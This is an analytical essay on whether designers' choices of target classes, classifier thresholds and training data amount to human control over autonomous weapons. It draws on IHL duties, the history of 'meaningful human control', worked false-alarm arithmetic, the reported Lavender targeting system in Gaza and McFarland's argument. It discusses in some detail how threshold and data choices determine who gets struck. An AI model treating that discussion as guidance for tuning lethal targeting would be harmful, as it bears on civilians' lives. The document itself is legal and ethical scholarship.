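# Whether engineers' design choices count as human control over autonomous weapons

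## What is decided before an autonomous weapon is used, and by whom

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention after someone activates it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and, in a crude form, landmines. Apart from landmines, militaries have mostly used them against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with an operator watching. Those limits are loosening, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. Militaries are bringing artificial intelligence into targeting, developing swarms, and using these weapons against more kinds of targets and in more places.

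People have long argued about whether humans still control the force that autonomous weapons apply. Some say they do, but that they exercise this control earlier than usual, when engineers decide what the weapon will attack. Critics answer that deciding what a machine may attack is different from deciding to attack.

In an invented example, a drone carries four small guided bombs and an infrared camera. A brigade launches it to search a valley, ten kilometres by ten, for two hours and attack any armoured vehicle it recognises. Its software compares each object in view with a target profile, which is a general description of what the weapon will treat as a target, in terms its sensors can detect. Here the profile is roughly the shape and heat pattern of a tank or an armoured personnel carrier. Eighty minutes into the flight, the software finds a match beside a barn, and the drone drops a bomb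 on it. This is one engagement, meaning one application of force by the weapon against one target. Nobody at the brigade knew about the vehicle or the barn, and nobody there could have stopped the attack, because enemy jamming had cut the radio link.

### Who settled what

Who decided to hit that vehicle? No one did, exactly, though at least six people made decisions that bear on it.

| Person | What they settled before launch |
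|---|---|
| Requirements officer | That the army wanted a weapon against armoured vehicles, which types count, and what rate of mistakes it would accept |
| Programmer | How the software turns a camera image into a score, what score is enough for an attack, and when the drone must hold fire |
| Data labeller | Which of the example pictures show an armoured vehicle, and which show a tractor, a bus or a burnt-out wreck |
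| Tester | Which terrain, weather and decoys to try the drone against, and whether it did well enough |
| Commander | Whether to use the drone at all, in this valley, on this day, given who else might be there |
| Operator | The search area, the time limit and the moment of launch |

The officer, the programmer, the labeller and the tester are designers in a broad sense. They work in the design stage, the period before deployment when people settle requirements, software, data and interfaces. The commander and the operator are users, who decide to deploy the weapon and set the limits of its mission. Years may pass between the designers' work and the users' decisions. The labeller may have worked for a contractor and never learned what the labelled pictures were for.

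After launch, nobody decides to strike a particular vehicle at a particular moment with particular people nearby. The ICRC likewise says that users of autonomous weapons do not choose, and probably will not know, what will trigger a strike, when and where it will happen, or whom else it will affect. The jammed drone is a harder case than most such weapons now in service, because an operator supervises almost all of those in real time and can intervene.

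Some existing weapons resemble the invented drone. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes Harpy, a munition that a crew can launch into an area without knowing where any target is. Harpy circles, picks up radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but the weapon finds the particular radar. Rafael's SPICE-250 is closer to the invented drone, because it recognises types of target in camera images from characteristics it learned before the strike. Sari thinks the machine does a larger share of the work in that case, since it has to use visible features as a proxy for the legally relevant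 ones.

The table also draws a clearer boundary around the weapon than real weapons have. Modern forces link sensors, analysis software and launchers into networks, and Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the parts working together may change with the circumstances. If a second drone's camera had found the vehicle and passed on its position, the engineers behind that camera would also belong in the table, and nobody could have listed them in advance.

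### What the word "autonomous" leaves open

We cannot tell whether anyone controls the drone from the fact that it is called autonomous. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view. Until recently the British Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition. It kept the word for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. The drone over the valley would not be autonomous under that definition.

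Lundgren and Wood object to defining any weapon as uncontrollable, because that prejudges the debate that follows. They are right, and defining a weapon as controlled has the same fault. The standard view avoids both faults because it concerns only the operator. The Pentagon's directive defines an operator as someone who operates a platform or weapon system, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026). A programmer who worked on a drone three years before its use is not an operator. The drone can therefore be autonomous despite her work, and her work may still count as control.

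The UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons took a similar view in September 2026, when it agreed on a description of these weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair recorded the group's understanding that a weapon still falls under the description if people have set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage. "Armoured vehicles in the valley" is such a category, but a particular formation that the attack's planners have themselves identified is not.

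### Three duties in an attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, places three duties on people who attack. In the case of the vehicle by the barn, each duty depends heavily on facts that nobody had at launch.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. The ICRC treats tanks and armoured personnel carriers as military objectives by nature, so a drone that hunts them is a fairly easy case. A drone that hunts utility trucks taken over by soldiers would be a much harder case, because fleeing civilians drive trucks of the same shape. Even a tank can be a difficult target, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to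 fight, and the crew may be standing beside it with their hands up.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It can be lawful to attack a tank alone on a hillside but unlawful to attack the same tank next to a barn where forty people are sheltering, even though the tank's heat pattern is identical in both places.

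The duty of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances.

Designers can do a lot for distinction, because a careful target profile and a good sensor make the drone less likely to bomb a tractor. They can do much less to protect the people in the barn, because whether the harm to them would be excessive depends on who is there that afternoon and how much the tank matters to the enemy by then. The ICRC concludes that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it operates. It adds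 that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. Others contest this reading of the law. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, replies that verification concerns the specific object under attack, so nobody can complete it before the weapon has found one. Both sides agree that no person is checking the target when the drone compares the vehicle by the barn with its profile, but they disagree about what the law permits.

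### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The control that people ought to keep over such weapons is usually called "meaningful human control", a term that began in a complaint about British policy. In a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry considered this entirely legal, provided that the system could properly assess the legal principles. But in March 2013 a minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. The next month Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, asked in *Killer Robots* (2013) how this promise fitted with the doctrine, and called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

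Article 36 named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed an object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. The group also anticipated the argument from design, at least in outline. It wrote that a person would always set some parameters of a fully autonomous weapon's mission, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

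As the phrase spread, people often left out "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noted this in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014). Without those words, control could mean control of the attack, the weapon or some of the weapon's functions. UNIDIR predicted that some people would take control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others would say that a reliable and predictable design was enough.

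Some of the vagueness of "meaningful human control" was deliberate. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), describe "meaningful" as mainly a sign that the policy community still has to work out what kind of control is necessary. Moyes was managing partner of Article 36, so this is close to an official explanation. One of the open questions they list is how far anyone can program human control into a machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helped states with different positions talk to each other, but also call it little more than an empty box. Because the phrase doesn't specify what control requires, a manufacturer can point to the drone's target profile, test results and rules for holding fire and call them, taken together, meaningful human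 control. Anyone who disagrees has to explain what is missing.

### Influence, constraint, control and responsibility

People arguing about design often conflate four claims: that design choices influence engagements, that they constrain them, that they control them, and that they make designers responsible for them. Evidence for one claim is often very poor evidence for the next.

It takes very little to influence an engagement. If the labeller had marked burnt-out wrecks as armoured vehicles, the drone might have bombed one. But rain on the lens also influences engagements, and so did the driver who parked beside the barn. A person can influence an engagement without knowing about it or intending to affect it.

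Constraint is more substantial. Suppose the programmer has written the software so that the drone never releases a bomb outside the search area. Barring a fault, she has made villagers outside that area safe from the drone. Inside the area, her rule doesn't determine whether the drone bombs the vehicle by the barn or another in the woods.

The real dispute is about control. On almost any account, a person who controls an outcome can make it go one way or another for their own reasons, and knows enough to do so. The programmer had that kind of control over the drone's general behaviour. It is much less clear that she had it over the engagement at the barn, since she had never heard of the barn. Roff and Moyes list predictable, reliable and transparent technology among the elements of control, and designers are responsible for most of that. But their list also includes accurate information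 for the user about the context, and timely human action, and they say explicitly that the qualities of the technology cannot ensure control on their own. Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the purposes of control: preventing malfunctions from harming protected people, making it possible to hold someone accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect life and property. A timer that disarms the drone after two hours plainly serves the first purpose, but it is hard to see how it could serve the other two.

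A person can have responsibility without control, or control without responsibility. A tester who skipped the trials in farmland may deserve blame for an engagement she had no power to direct. A programmer whose software did exactly what she meant it to do may not deserve blame if the commander sent the drone somewhere its manual ruled out. Some accounts, including those of Article 36 and of Roff and Moyes, define control so that accountability is one of its elements. That is reasonable as policy, but it means nobody can first show that designers had control and then infer that they are accountable, because showing control would already require showing accountability.

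### Three answers

The boldest answer is that designing the weapon counts as controlling it. On this view, a drone has no purposes of its own and carries out instructions that people wrote, so those people control what it does. This requires an argument that someone who writes a general rule has thereby decided the cases that fall under it, including cases she never imagined. The software must also behave as its developers expect, which is harder to guarantee when it learned to classify from examples.

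A more modest answer is that design contributes to control but does not amount to it. The programmer and the tester make the drone predictable enough for a commander to use with judgement, and control comes from their work and the commander's judgement together. But "contributes" can mean very little, since even the weather contributes in a sense. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to say what designers add, what users must add, and what happens when users add nothing.

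The third answer is that design only spreads responsibility. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the people involved in such a weapon to defend themselves by pointing to their limited part in the decision, or to the system's complexity and unpredictable behaviour. Having many contributors is not enough to prove the point, since hospitals and airlines also divide up work and still hold people responsible for disasters. The sceptic has to show that something about these weapons makes the excuses valid. In the invented case the excuses seem fairly strong, since the commander can say that the army had certified the drone for use against armoured vehicles, and the tester can say that nobody asked her about barns.

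## How target classes, thresholds and training data shape later engagements

The drone over the valley bombed the vehicle by the barn because its software gave that vehicle a score above the decision threshold. The software classifies any object that scores above this threshold as a target. The programmer chose the threshold, and the labeller prepared the pictures used to train the software. How much they controlled depends on what their choices determined and what they could know when they made them.

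### From a legal category to a bomb

No camera can detect a military objective as such, because an object can qualify through its location, purpose or use as well as its nature. The ICRC's examples include a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross and a hotel that temporarily houses troops, but the hotel looks much the same after the troops leave.

The requirements officer therefore replaces the legal category with a target class, a kind of object that the army will treat as a military objective wherever the drone finds one. Here the class is tanks and armoured personnel carriers. He knows the enemy's equipment and has probably taken legal advice, but he doesn't know which vehicles the drones will meet. His choice determines which legal mistakes the drones would make even with perfect software. A drone that recognised every tank would still bomb one displayed as a war memorial, or one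 whose crew were climbing out to surrender. Such cases are uncommon with tanks, which is partly why the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Flawless recognition would help very little with requisitioned trucks, because their status changes with their use.

Laura Bruun and Marta Bo describe a similar contrast in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). At a workshop, experts discussed two hypothetical munitions that circle over an area until they find a target. One targeted weapons stores and the other temporary command centres. Both relied on proxies, which are indirect signs (such as a building's layout and materials) of something that a sensor cannot measure. The experts saw a risk of mistakes with both, but a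 larger one with command centres, because a building becomes a command centre through what people do in it. Software trained on too narrow a set of examples might classify worshippers coming and going as enemy activity.

The labeller then turns the target class into examples by sorting thousands of infrared pictures with the help of a short written guide. She soon meets cases that the officer never considered, such as a tank without its turret or an armoured ambulance. The law protects medical vehicles, but a painted red cross may not show up in infrared. When she labels the ambulance, she is settling a question of legal compliance with only the picture and the guide to go on. The software will then classify as an "armoured vehicle" whatever resembles the pictures she gave that label. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* warns that without lawyers at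 this stage, technical choices end up settling important questions of legal compliance.

Next the programmer trains a classifier, a program that takes in a picture and returns a score, here between 0 and 1. The program contains many adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs it on the labelled pictures, compares each score with the label, and changes the numbers slightly so that pictures labelled "armoured vehicle" score higher and the others lower. It repeats this many times. The programmer chooses the type of model and how heavily to penalise a missed tank compared with a wrongly flagged tractor, but she doesn't choose which features of the pictures will raise the score.

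The programmer also sets the threshold, and she can learn from the tester's results what share of tanks the software would catch at each possible setting and what share of tractors it would flag by mistake. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, list thresholds, training data and testing among the choices through which companies affect whether a military can use a system lawfully, though few of those companies advertise legal expertise. An army could ask for a threshold that its users can adjust, in which case the programmer sets only the starting value.

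A score above the threshold leads to an attack unless something else prevents it, such as the edge of the search area or one of the programmer's rules for holding fire. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues 2020) points out that this removes the user's discretion not to shoot, unless someone is supervising the weapon and has the time and means to intervene. Unlike a soldier who sees a tank beside a barn, the drone cannot hold fire for a reason that nobody wrote into its rules in advance.

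### Written signatures and learned classifiers

Long before machine learning, engineers wrote target profiles by hand. For the drone, a programmer might write that an armoured vehicle is six to ten metres long, has a hot engine and moves at less than 80 kilometres an hour. This is a signature, a fixed pattern that the software compares with what the sensor detects. It is crude, since a combine harvester would also match it. But the programmer chose every condition, so she can explain any engagement by listing the conditions the vehicle met. If a colleague points out the problem with harvesters, she can add a condition to exclude them. Written rules can still be disastrously broad, as when a Patriot battery in 2003 classified a British jet as a hostile missile and shot it down.

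Nobody writes such a list for a learned classifier. In an analysis of Israeli military software, Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that developers set these systems' instructions and parameters, but an algorithm forms the working assumptions by processing the training data. Suppose most of the tanks in the labeller's pictures stood in mud and most of the tractors stood on tarmac. The classifier could do well on those pictures by giving muddy scenes a higher score, although nobody had decided that mud was a sign of the enemy. SIPRI warns of such unintended correlations. If the drone then bombed a tractor in a muddy field, the programmer could report the tractor's score but might be unable to say what had raised it.

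Boulanin and colleagues call this "unpredictability by design" and say it adds to the distance in time and space that already separates the user's decision from its effects. The ICRC goes further, arguing that nobody can lawfully use a weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, because that would amount to firing blind. It is especially concerned about weapons that keep learning after launch. The drone in the example does not, because its classifier stays fixed once the programmer finishes training it.

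A tester can predict how often a classifier will be wrong without knowing why, by running it on 50,000 new pictures and counting the errors. Human Rights Watch calls the criteria that such software develops "technically impossible to scrutinize". That may be true of the criteria, but testers can still check the results if someone knows what each picture shows. A classifier that flags one tractor in a thousand for obscure reasons may well be safer than a clear rule that flags every harvester.

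The two methods still give the programmer different kinds of influence. When she writes a signature, she decides what makes something a target, whereas when she trains a classifier, she decides which examples to use and how many mistakes to tolerate. She can then only estimate from tests how often the classifier will be right, and that estimate is reliable only to the extent that the place of use resembles the test conditions.

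### The same software in different places

Suppose the brigade's drones examine 10,000 vehicles during a campaign, 100 of them military and 9,900 civilian. In tests, the programmer found a threshold that catches 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. At those rates, the drones would flag 90 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones, so more than half of the flagged vehicles would be civilian even though the test rates sound good.

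She therefore raises the threshold, and the software now flags 70% of the military vehicles and 0.1% of the civilian ones, which gives 70 correct detections and about 10 false ones. Compared with the looser setting, 20 more enemy vehicles escape and about 89 fewer civilian vehicles are wrongly flagged. She can't determine by measurement whether this is a good exchange, because that depends on how much harm an escaped tank will do and how much risk to a family in a car is acceptable. Her choice is therefore partly a moral and legal judgement, even though she records it as a number in a settings file.

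Another brigade now uses the same drones, with unchanged software and the stricter threshold, in a district where only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are military. The drones flag 7 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones. Back in the first district, dust in the air raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the same software flags 70 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones.

| Threshold and place | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of all flagged |
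|---|---|---|---|
| Looser threshold, 100 military vehicles | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Stricter threshold, 100 military vehicles | 70 | about 10 | 12% |
| Stricter threshold, 10 military vehicles | 7 | about 10 | 59% |
| Stricter threshold, 100 military vehicles, dust | 70 | about 50 | 41% |

If the software catches a share *d* of *m* military vehicles and wrongly flags a share *f* of *c* civilian ones, the drones will flag about *d* × *m* vehicles correctly and *f* × *c* by mistake. Mistakes outnumber correct flags whenever *c*/*m* is larger than *d*/*f*. At the looser threshold, *d*/*f* is 90, so most flags are mistakes once there are more than 90 civilian vehicles for each military one. At the stricter threshold, the ratio would have to exceed 700.

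The programmer and the tester can establish *d* and *f* under test conditions, but dust can change *f* in use without anyone choosing it. The numbers *m* and *c* depend on where the commander sends the drones and who happens to be driving there, so the place of use also helps determine who is hit. Limiting each drone to four bombs reduces the number of attacks but not the proportion that go wrong. With the looser threshold, about two of every four bombs would fall on civilian vehicles if the drones meet vehicles in random order and attack every one they flag until the bombs run out.

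Published figures can omit information that a commander needs. According to Grosswald's *Britain Gains Access to Ukraine's Battlefield-AI Corpus*, software trained on Ukrainian battlefield data analyses more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and identifies about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The 70% figure comes from a ministry's own unaudited account. It corresponds to *d*, and nobody can work out from *d* alone how many of the flagged objects were really targets.

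The score can mislead in a similar way. A score of 0.9 may mean a 90% chance that a vehicle is military in the labeller's collection, but a much lower chance where military vehicles are rarer. Suppose that half of her pictures show military vehicles, as they might if she wanted plenty of examples of each kind. In the first district, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so a score of 0.9 would go with about 9 military vehicles for every 99 civilian ones, or a chance of one in twelve. A commander who read the score as a probability would overestimate the chance more than tenfold.

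Testing to the stricter standard also takes more work than one might expect. Software that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a test of 300. To rule out a false alarm rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, and another 3,000 to rule it out in dust. Just Security reasonably concludes that no testing programme can predict every outcome and that commanders must have information about how a system fails under particular conditions.

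The law does not set an acceptable value for *f*. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon against enemy troop carriers would be indiscriminate where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Read strictly, that would rule out every row of the table, because even in the best row a commander who knew the figures would expect about ten civilian vehicles to trigger attacks. SIPRI treats the standard of certainty for verifying targets with AI as an open question. The requirements officer who writes "no more than 0.1%" into a specification is therefore making his own judgement about the law and about what the army can accept.

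### Wrong labels, narrow data and changed conditions

Test results can be wrong even for the conditions of the test if the labels are wrong. One tractor labelled as a tank will have little effect, since thousands of correct labels outweigh it. A consistent error does more damage. Suppose labellers follow a guide that counts burnt-out wrecks as armoured vehicles, so the classifier gives wrecks high scores. If the test pictures were labelled using the same guide, the tester will record every wreck that the software flags as a success. More testing of this sort won't reveal the error. Someone has to compare the labels with the law, or with what was actually on the ground.

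Correctly labelled training data can still cover too little of the world. Bruun and Bo, in the SIPRI report, use "bias" to mean a systemic, unfair and unintended tilt in a system for or against certain people. They trace it to social inequalities that enter the data, to developers' choices and to the way people use a system. In one of their examples, a system's training data on enemy behaviour includes groups of young men with weapons. The system may wrongly classify men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, as lawful targets.

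An average error rate can hide this kind of problem. Suppose that 200 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles in the first district are a local make of farm machine that appears in none of the training pictures. The software wrongly flags 5% of these machines and no other civilian vehicles, so all 10 mistakes affect farmers. The error rate across all civilian vehicles is still about 0.1%, which is just what the specification allows. In a district where half of the 9,900 civilian vehicles were machines of this make, the drones would flag almost 250 of them. The tester could have found the problem by reporting results for each type of vehicle, but only if she knew the machine existed and had pictures of it.

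SIPRI distinguishes misidentification from a failure to identify, in which software doesn't detect a person who is there. Software that has never processed pictures of people in wheelchairs may miss them. This matters even for a drone that attacks only vehicles. If its programmer has written a rule that it must hold fire when it detects people within fifty metres of the target, the rule protects only the people the software can detect. Software may also fail to recognise surrender. Workshop participants considered a hypothetical munition, for use against people, that would not attack anyone holding both arms above the head. They objected that people in other cultures surrender in other ways. A developer who wanted to cover those other ways might have little to train on, because surrender is rare and pictures of it are scarce.

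Training data that matched the place of use at launch may stop matching it, which is called data drift. SIPRI gives the example of disability, which has risen from around 16% of a population in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Civilians also change how they travel. In the valley, farmers might weld steel plates to their tractors after the first month of shelling, making them look more like armoured vehicles. The enemy can also deliberately cover tanks with netting or leave heated decoys in fields. A programmer can update the software if someone reports the change to her, but a drone that has lost its radio link and hit the wrong vehicle may produce no report.

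SIPRI's evidence consists of existing literature, five interviews and the workshop, which dealt with hypothetical cases. This evidence supports the claim that biased data could lead to unlawful attacks, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Most of the report's more worrying examples concern people or buildings, which are harder to classify than tanks. But SIPRI argues that designers can foresee and reduce much of the harm. It suggests that a state could fail in its duty of care by selecting data negligently, for instance by using only material from Western media outlets.

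Governments and researchers increasingly treat data as a subject of its own. UNIDIR (2026), describing military AI as of March 2025, lists data among the main areas of shared understanding. *Bytes and Battles*, by UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina, discusses how the governance of civilian data might offer lessons for armed forces. But agreement that data matter does not settle how the labeller should treat armoured ambulances, and someone with authority still needs to decide that before training starts.

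### Lavender

People who have worked with targeting software rarely describe its training data and thresholds in public, but some did so for Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender recommended targets and was not an autonomous weapon. As Human Rights Watch points out, a human decided on each attack and carried it out separately. The case is relevant to how labels and thresholds affect which people a military treats as targets, but it cannot show how an autonomous weapon behaves.

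The main account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published with the Israeli outlet Local Call and based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone's likelihood of being a militant from 1 to 100. The software based its ratings on the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer said that, at its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

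A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. In his view, this made the software more likely to select civilians by mistake, even if those employees were considered lawful targets, because their communication patterns resembled those of other civilians. If he is right, the label error was consistent, because whoever assembled the data defined "operative" broadly and the software then applied that definition to most of the population.

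The sources also said the threshold changed. A senior officer, whom the article calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors constantly demanded more targets. He said the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the definition was broader, the software marked civil defence personnel and police officers.

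According to these sources, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged 90% of them to be correctly linked to Hamas. This figure corresponds to the last column of the table above. If it held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such link. But it applies to the threshold in force when staff took the sample. A lower threshold adds people with lower ratings, who are probably more often misidentified, so nobody could safely assume 90% on days when officers lowered it. And if the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

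The sources said the checks on individual targets were very brief. B. spent about 20 seconds on each supposed junior militant, mainly confirming that the person was a man. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that there has been no sign of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. The IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and maintained this description in an update of 19 October 2026. It says that nobody may identify a target from Lavender alone, that a trained analyst must examine each case independently, and that a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict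 whether a person is one.

Some of the disagreement is about whether people followed the rules, and both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent checks that its officers skip under pressure. But the denial of any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of data science in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described software that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes he was describing either Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture came before the war, so it cannot confirm what the officers said about training data or lowered thresholds in Gaza. The wider press coverage adds little confirmation either. +972 shared its sources' accounts with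 the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the two outlets relied on the same people.

Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data cover people the military already regards as militants and many others about whom it has reached no conclusion. This makes *f* very hard to measure, because the testers have no confirmed civilians on whom to count false alarms unless someone first investigates a sample. In a population of 2.3 million, even a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly mark roughly 23,000 people.

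If the officers' account is accurate, the engineers did much to determine who would be at risk when they chose whose data to include. Their superiors and colleagues then changed the result by adjusting a threshold, without retraining the system. An army could do the same with an autonomous weapon whose threshold users can adjust, and nobody would check the target before the attack, even for twenty seconds.

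## The argument that writing the software is exercising control

The drone's makers can defend the attack by the barn on the grounds that no machine decided anything, because the drone was running a program that people had written. Tim McFarland, who has a doctorate in law and a degree in mechanical engineering, set out a general version of this defence in *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (2018), a guest post on the ICRC's law blog. He was not writing for the ICRC, whose own 2026 position paper warns of a potential loss of human control over the use of force.

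McFarland points out that an autonomous weapon contains a computer that processes information from sensors and other sources and sends instructions to the weapon. People write the computer's software, and unless something malfunctions, that software determines everything the weapon does, including whether and when it attacks. A computer can't make decisions the way a person does, so it only carries out a process that people have defined. McFarland concludes that autonomous control is a kind of human control, even if nobody can watch the weapon or intervene. On this view, an army that chooses between a manual weapon and an autonomous one is choosing between a decision a person makes during the attack and a decision process that people wrote into software earlier.

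He doesn't claim that this control is always good enough. He takes meaningful human control to be whatever human or technical measures will make an operation follow the commander's intent and the law, which may require a great deal of live supervision or none. He deliberately sets aside the objections that autonomous killing offends the dignity of its victims or makes wars easier to start. If those objections hold, he thinks there may be a case for requiring human involvement, but as a requirement separate from control.

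The argument is right that the control an operator gives up need not pass to the machine, though people often talk as if control were a fixed amount split between the two. The drone has no aims of its own, so if nobody at the brigade chose the vehicle by the barn, it doesn't follow that the drone chose it in any sense that matters morally.

But McFarland leaves open which humans are in control. In his post, the person who decides to launch an attack may just be whoever activates the weapon, and the control system is that person's means of carrying out the attack. A rifle is also a means of control, but the soldier controls the shot, not the gunsmith. Anyone who thinks the programmer controls the engagement has to show that she is more like the soldier than the gunsmith. The most promising reason is that she decided in advance when the drone would attack, which no gunsmith does.

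### Who wrote the software

Language models now write a good deal of the software, so saying that humans write it is less natural than it was in 2018. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, notes that the defence industry already uses agents built on language models to help develop, test and monitor AI models. An army could fairly answer that an engineer asked for the code, read it and approved it. But her control then comes from checking the code rather than writing it, and an engineer who approves ten thousand lines without reading them has very little control.

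Software that learns poses a harder problem for the argument. Suppose the programmer trains two classifiers with identical code, one on the labeller's pictures and the other on pictures from a desert war. A drone using one classifier bombs the vehicle by the barn, and a drone using the other flies past it. Her code cannot have determined the difference. McFarland thinks learning changes nothing, because human-written software still determines how the weapon learns. But what the weapon learns also depends on the data. He could add that people chose the data. This reply works fairly well for a classifier that stays fixed after training, since people wrote the code and chose the data before launch. It works less well for a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because some of its data will come from the battlefield, and the enemy may supply them.

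A reader raised this problem in the comments below the post, saying he could accept that programmers had control until the machine learned something, but not afterwards. McFarland replied that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn, so that anything it learned stayed within legal and ethical limits, and would have to verify the learning part like any other program. He also listed questions that he thought nobody had fully answered. Must developers anticipate every possible change in behaviour, or only keep the changes within bounds? Does the weapon need a new legal review each time it learns something significant, or should reviewers examine the learning process itself? He admitted that the answers could change the debate.

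This reply is sensible, but it weakens the original argument considerably. In the post, autonomous control counts as human control because people wrote the software, whereas the comments add the requirement that people show beforehand that whatever the software learns will stay within limits. Developers who skipped that work would still have written the software. McFarland can say that their weapon is under a poor kind of human control, but then "human control" describes every weapon, including those that nobody should use.

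Developers can check a limit quite rigorously if it doesn't depend on recognising things, but can only estimate how well the weapon will keep to one that does. The programmer's rule that the drone never drops a bomb outside the search area needs only a map and the drone's position. She can put it in ordinary code between the classifier and the bomb release, and a colleague can check that code line by line, whatever the classifier has learned. She can't write a similar rule against bombing tractors, because the drone can identify tractors only through the classifier.

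Verification also takes time that armies may not have. In the US Army, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidate its legal approval, so the weapon needs a new review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* calls the central review process far too slow for the pace of innovation in Ukraine, and adds that autonomous programming has made it easier to modify weapons at the front. A soldier who rewrites the drone's target profile in a trench knows the valley much better than the original programmer did. If writing the software were enough to give someone control, he would have at least as much as the programmer had. By the standard in McFarland's reply, he may have less, because nobody has tested what he wrote.

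### Malfunctions and unforeseen results

McFarland's exception for malfunctions is hard to apply when a drone uses a trained classifier. If the programmer has written a target signature by hand and the drone attacks something that doesn't match it, the drone has malfunctioned. But suppose a trained classifier has come to associate mud with tanks, and the drone bombs a tractor in a muddy field. The software ran every instruction correctly. If this was not a malfunction, then bombing the tractor was an exercise of human control, although everyone involved wanted the drone to leave tractors alone. If it was a malfunction, the exception covers every mistaken classification, and people control the drone only when it happens to do what they wanted.

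Even software without errors can determine a result that its author doesn't control. A programmer might write that a drone should attack if the millionth digit of pi is odd, without knowing the digit. Her program determines whether the drone will attack, because the digit is fixed, but she hasn't chosen whether it will. She would have chosen if she had looked up the digit first. The program is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she knows.

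Elke Schwarz made a related argument on the same blog six weeks after McFarland's post, in the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018). She rejects the assumption that people fully direct technology just because they made it and use it for their own ends. She argues that neural networks may carry out calculations that even their programmers can't understand, and that people would need to understand the data, its origins and the logic of the algorithms to keep control of the moral decisions. This is probably too strict as a general rule, since people control many things whose workings they don't understand. Most drivers couldn't explain a gearbox, but they know what the car will do when they turn the wheel. The programmer, however, often can't say what the drone will do when it meets a new kind of vehicle.

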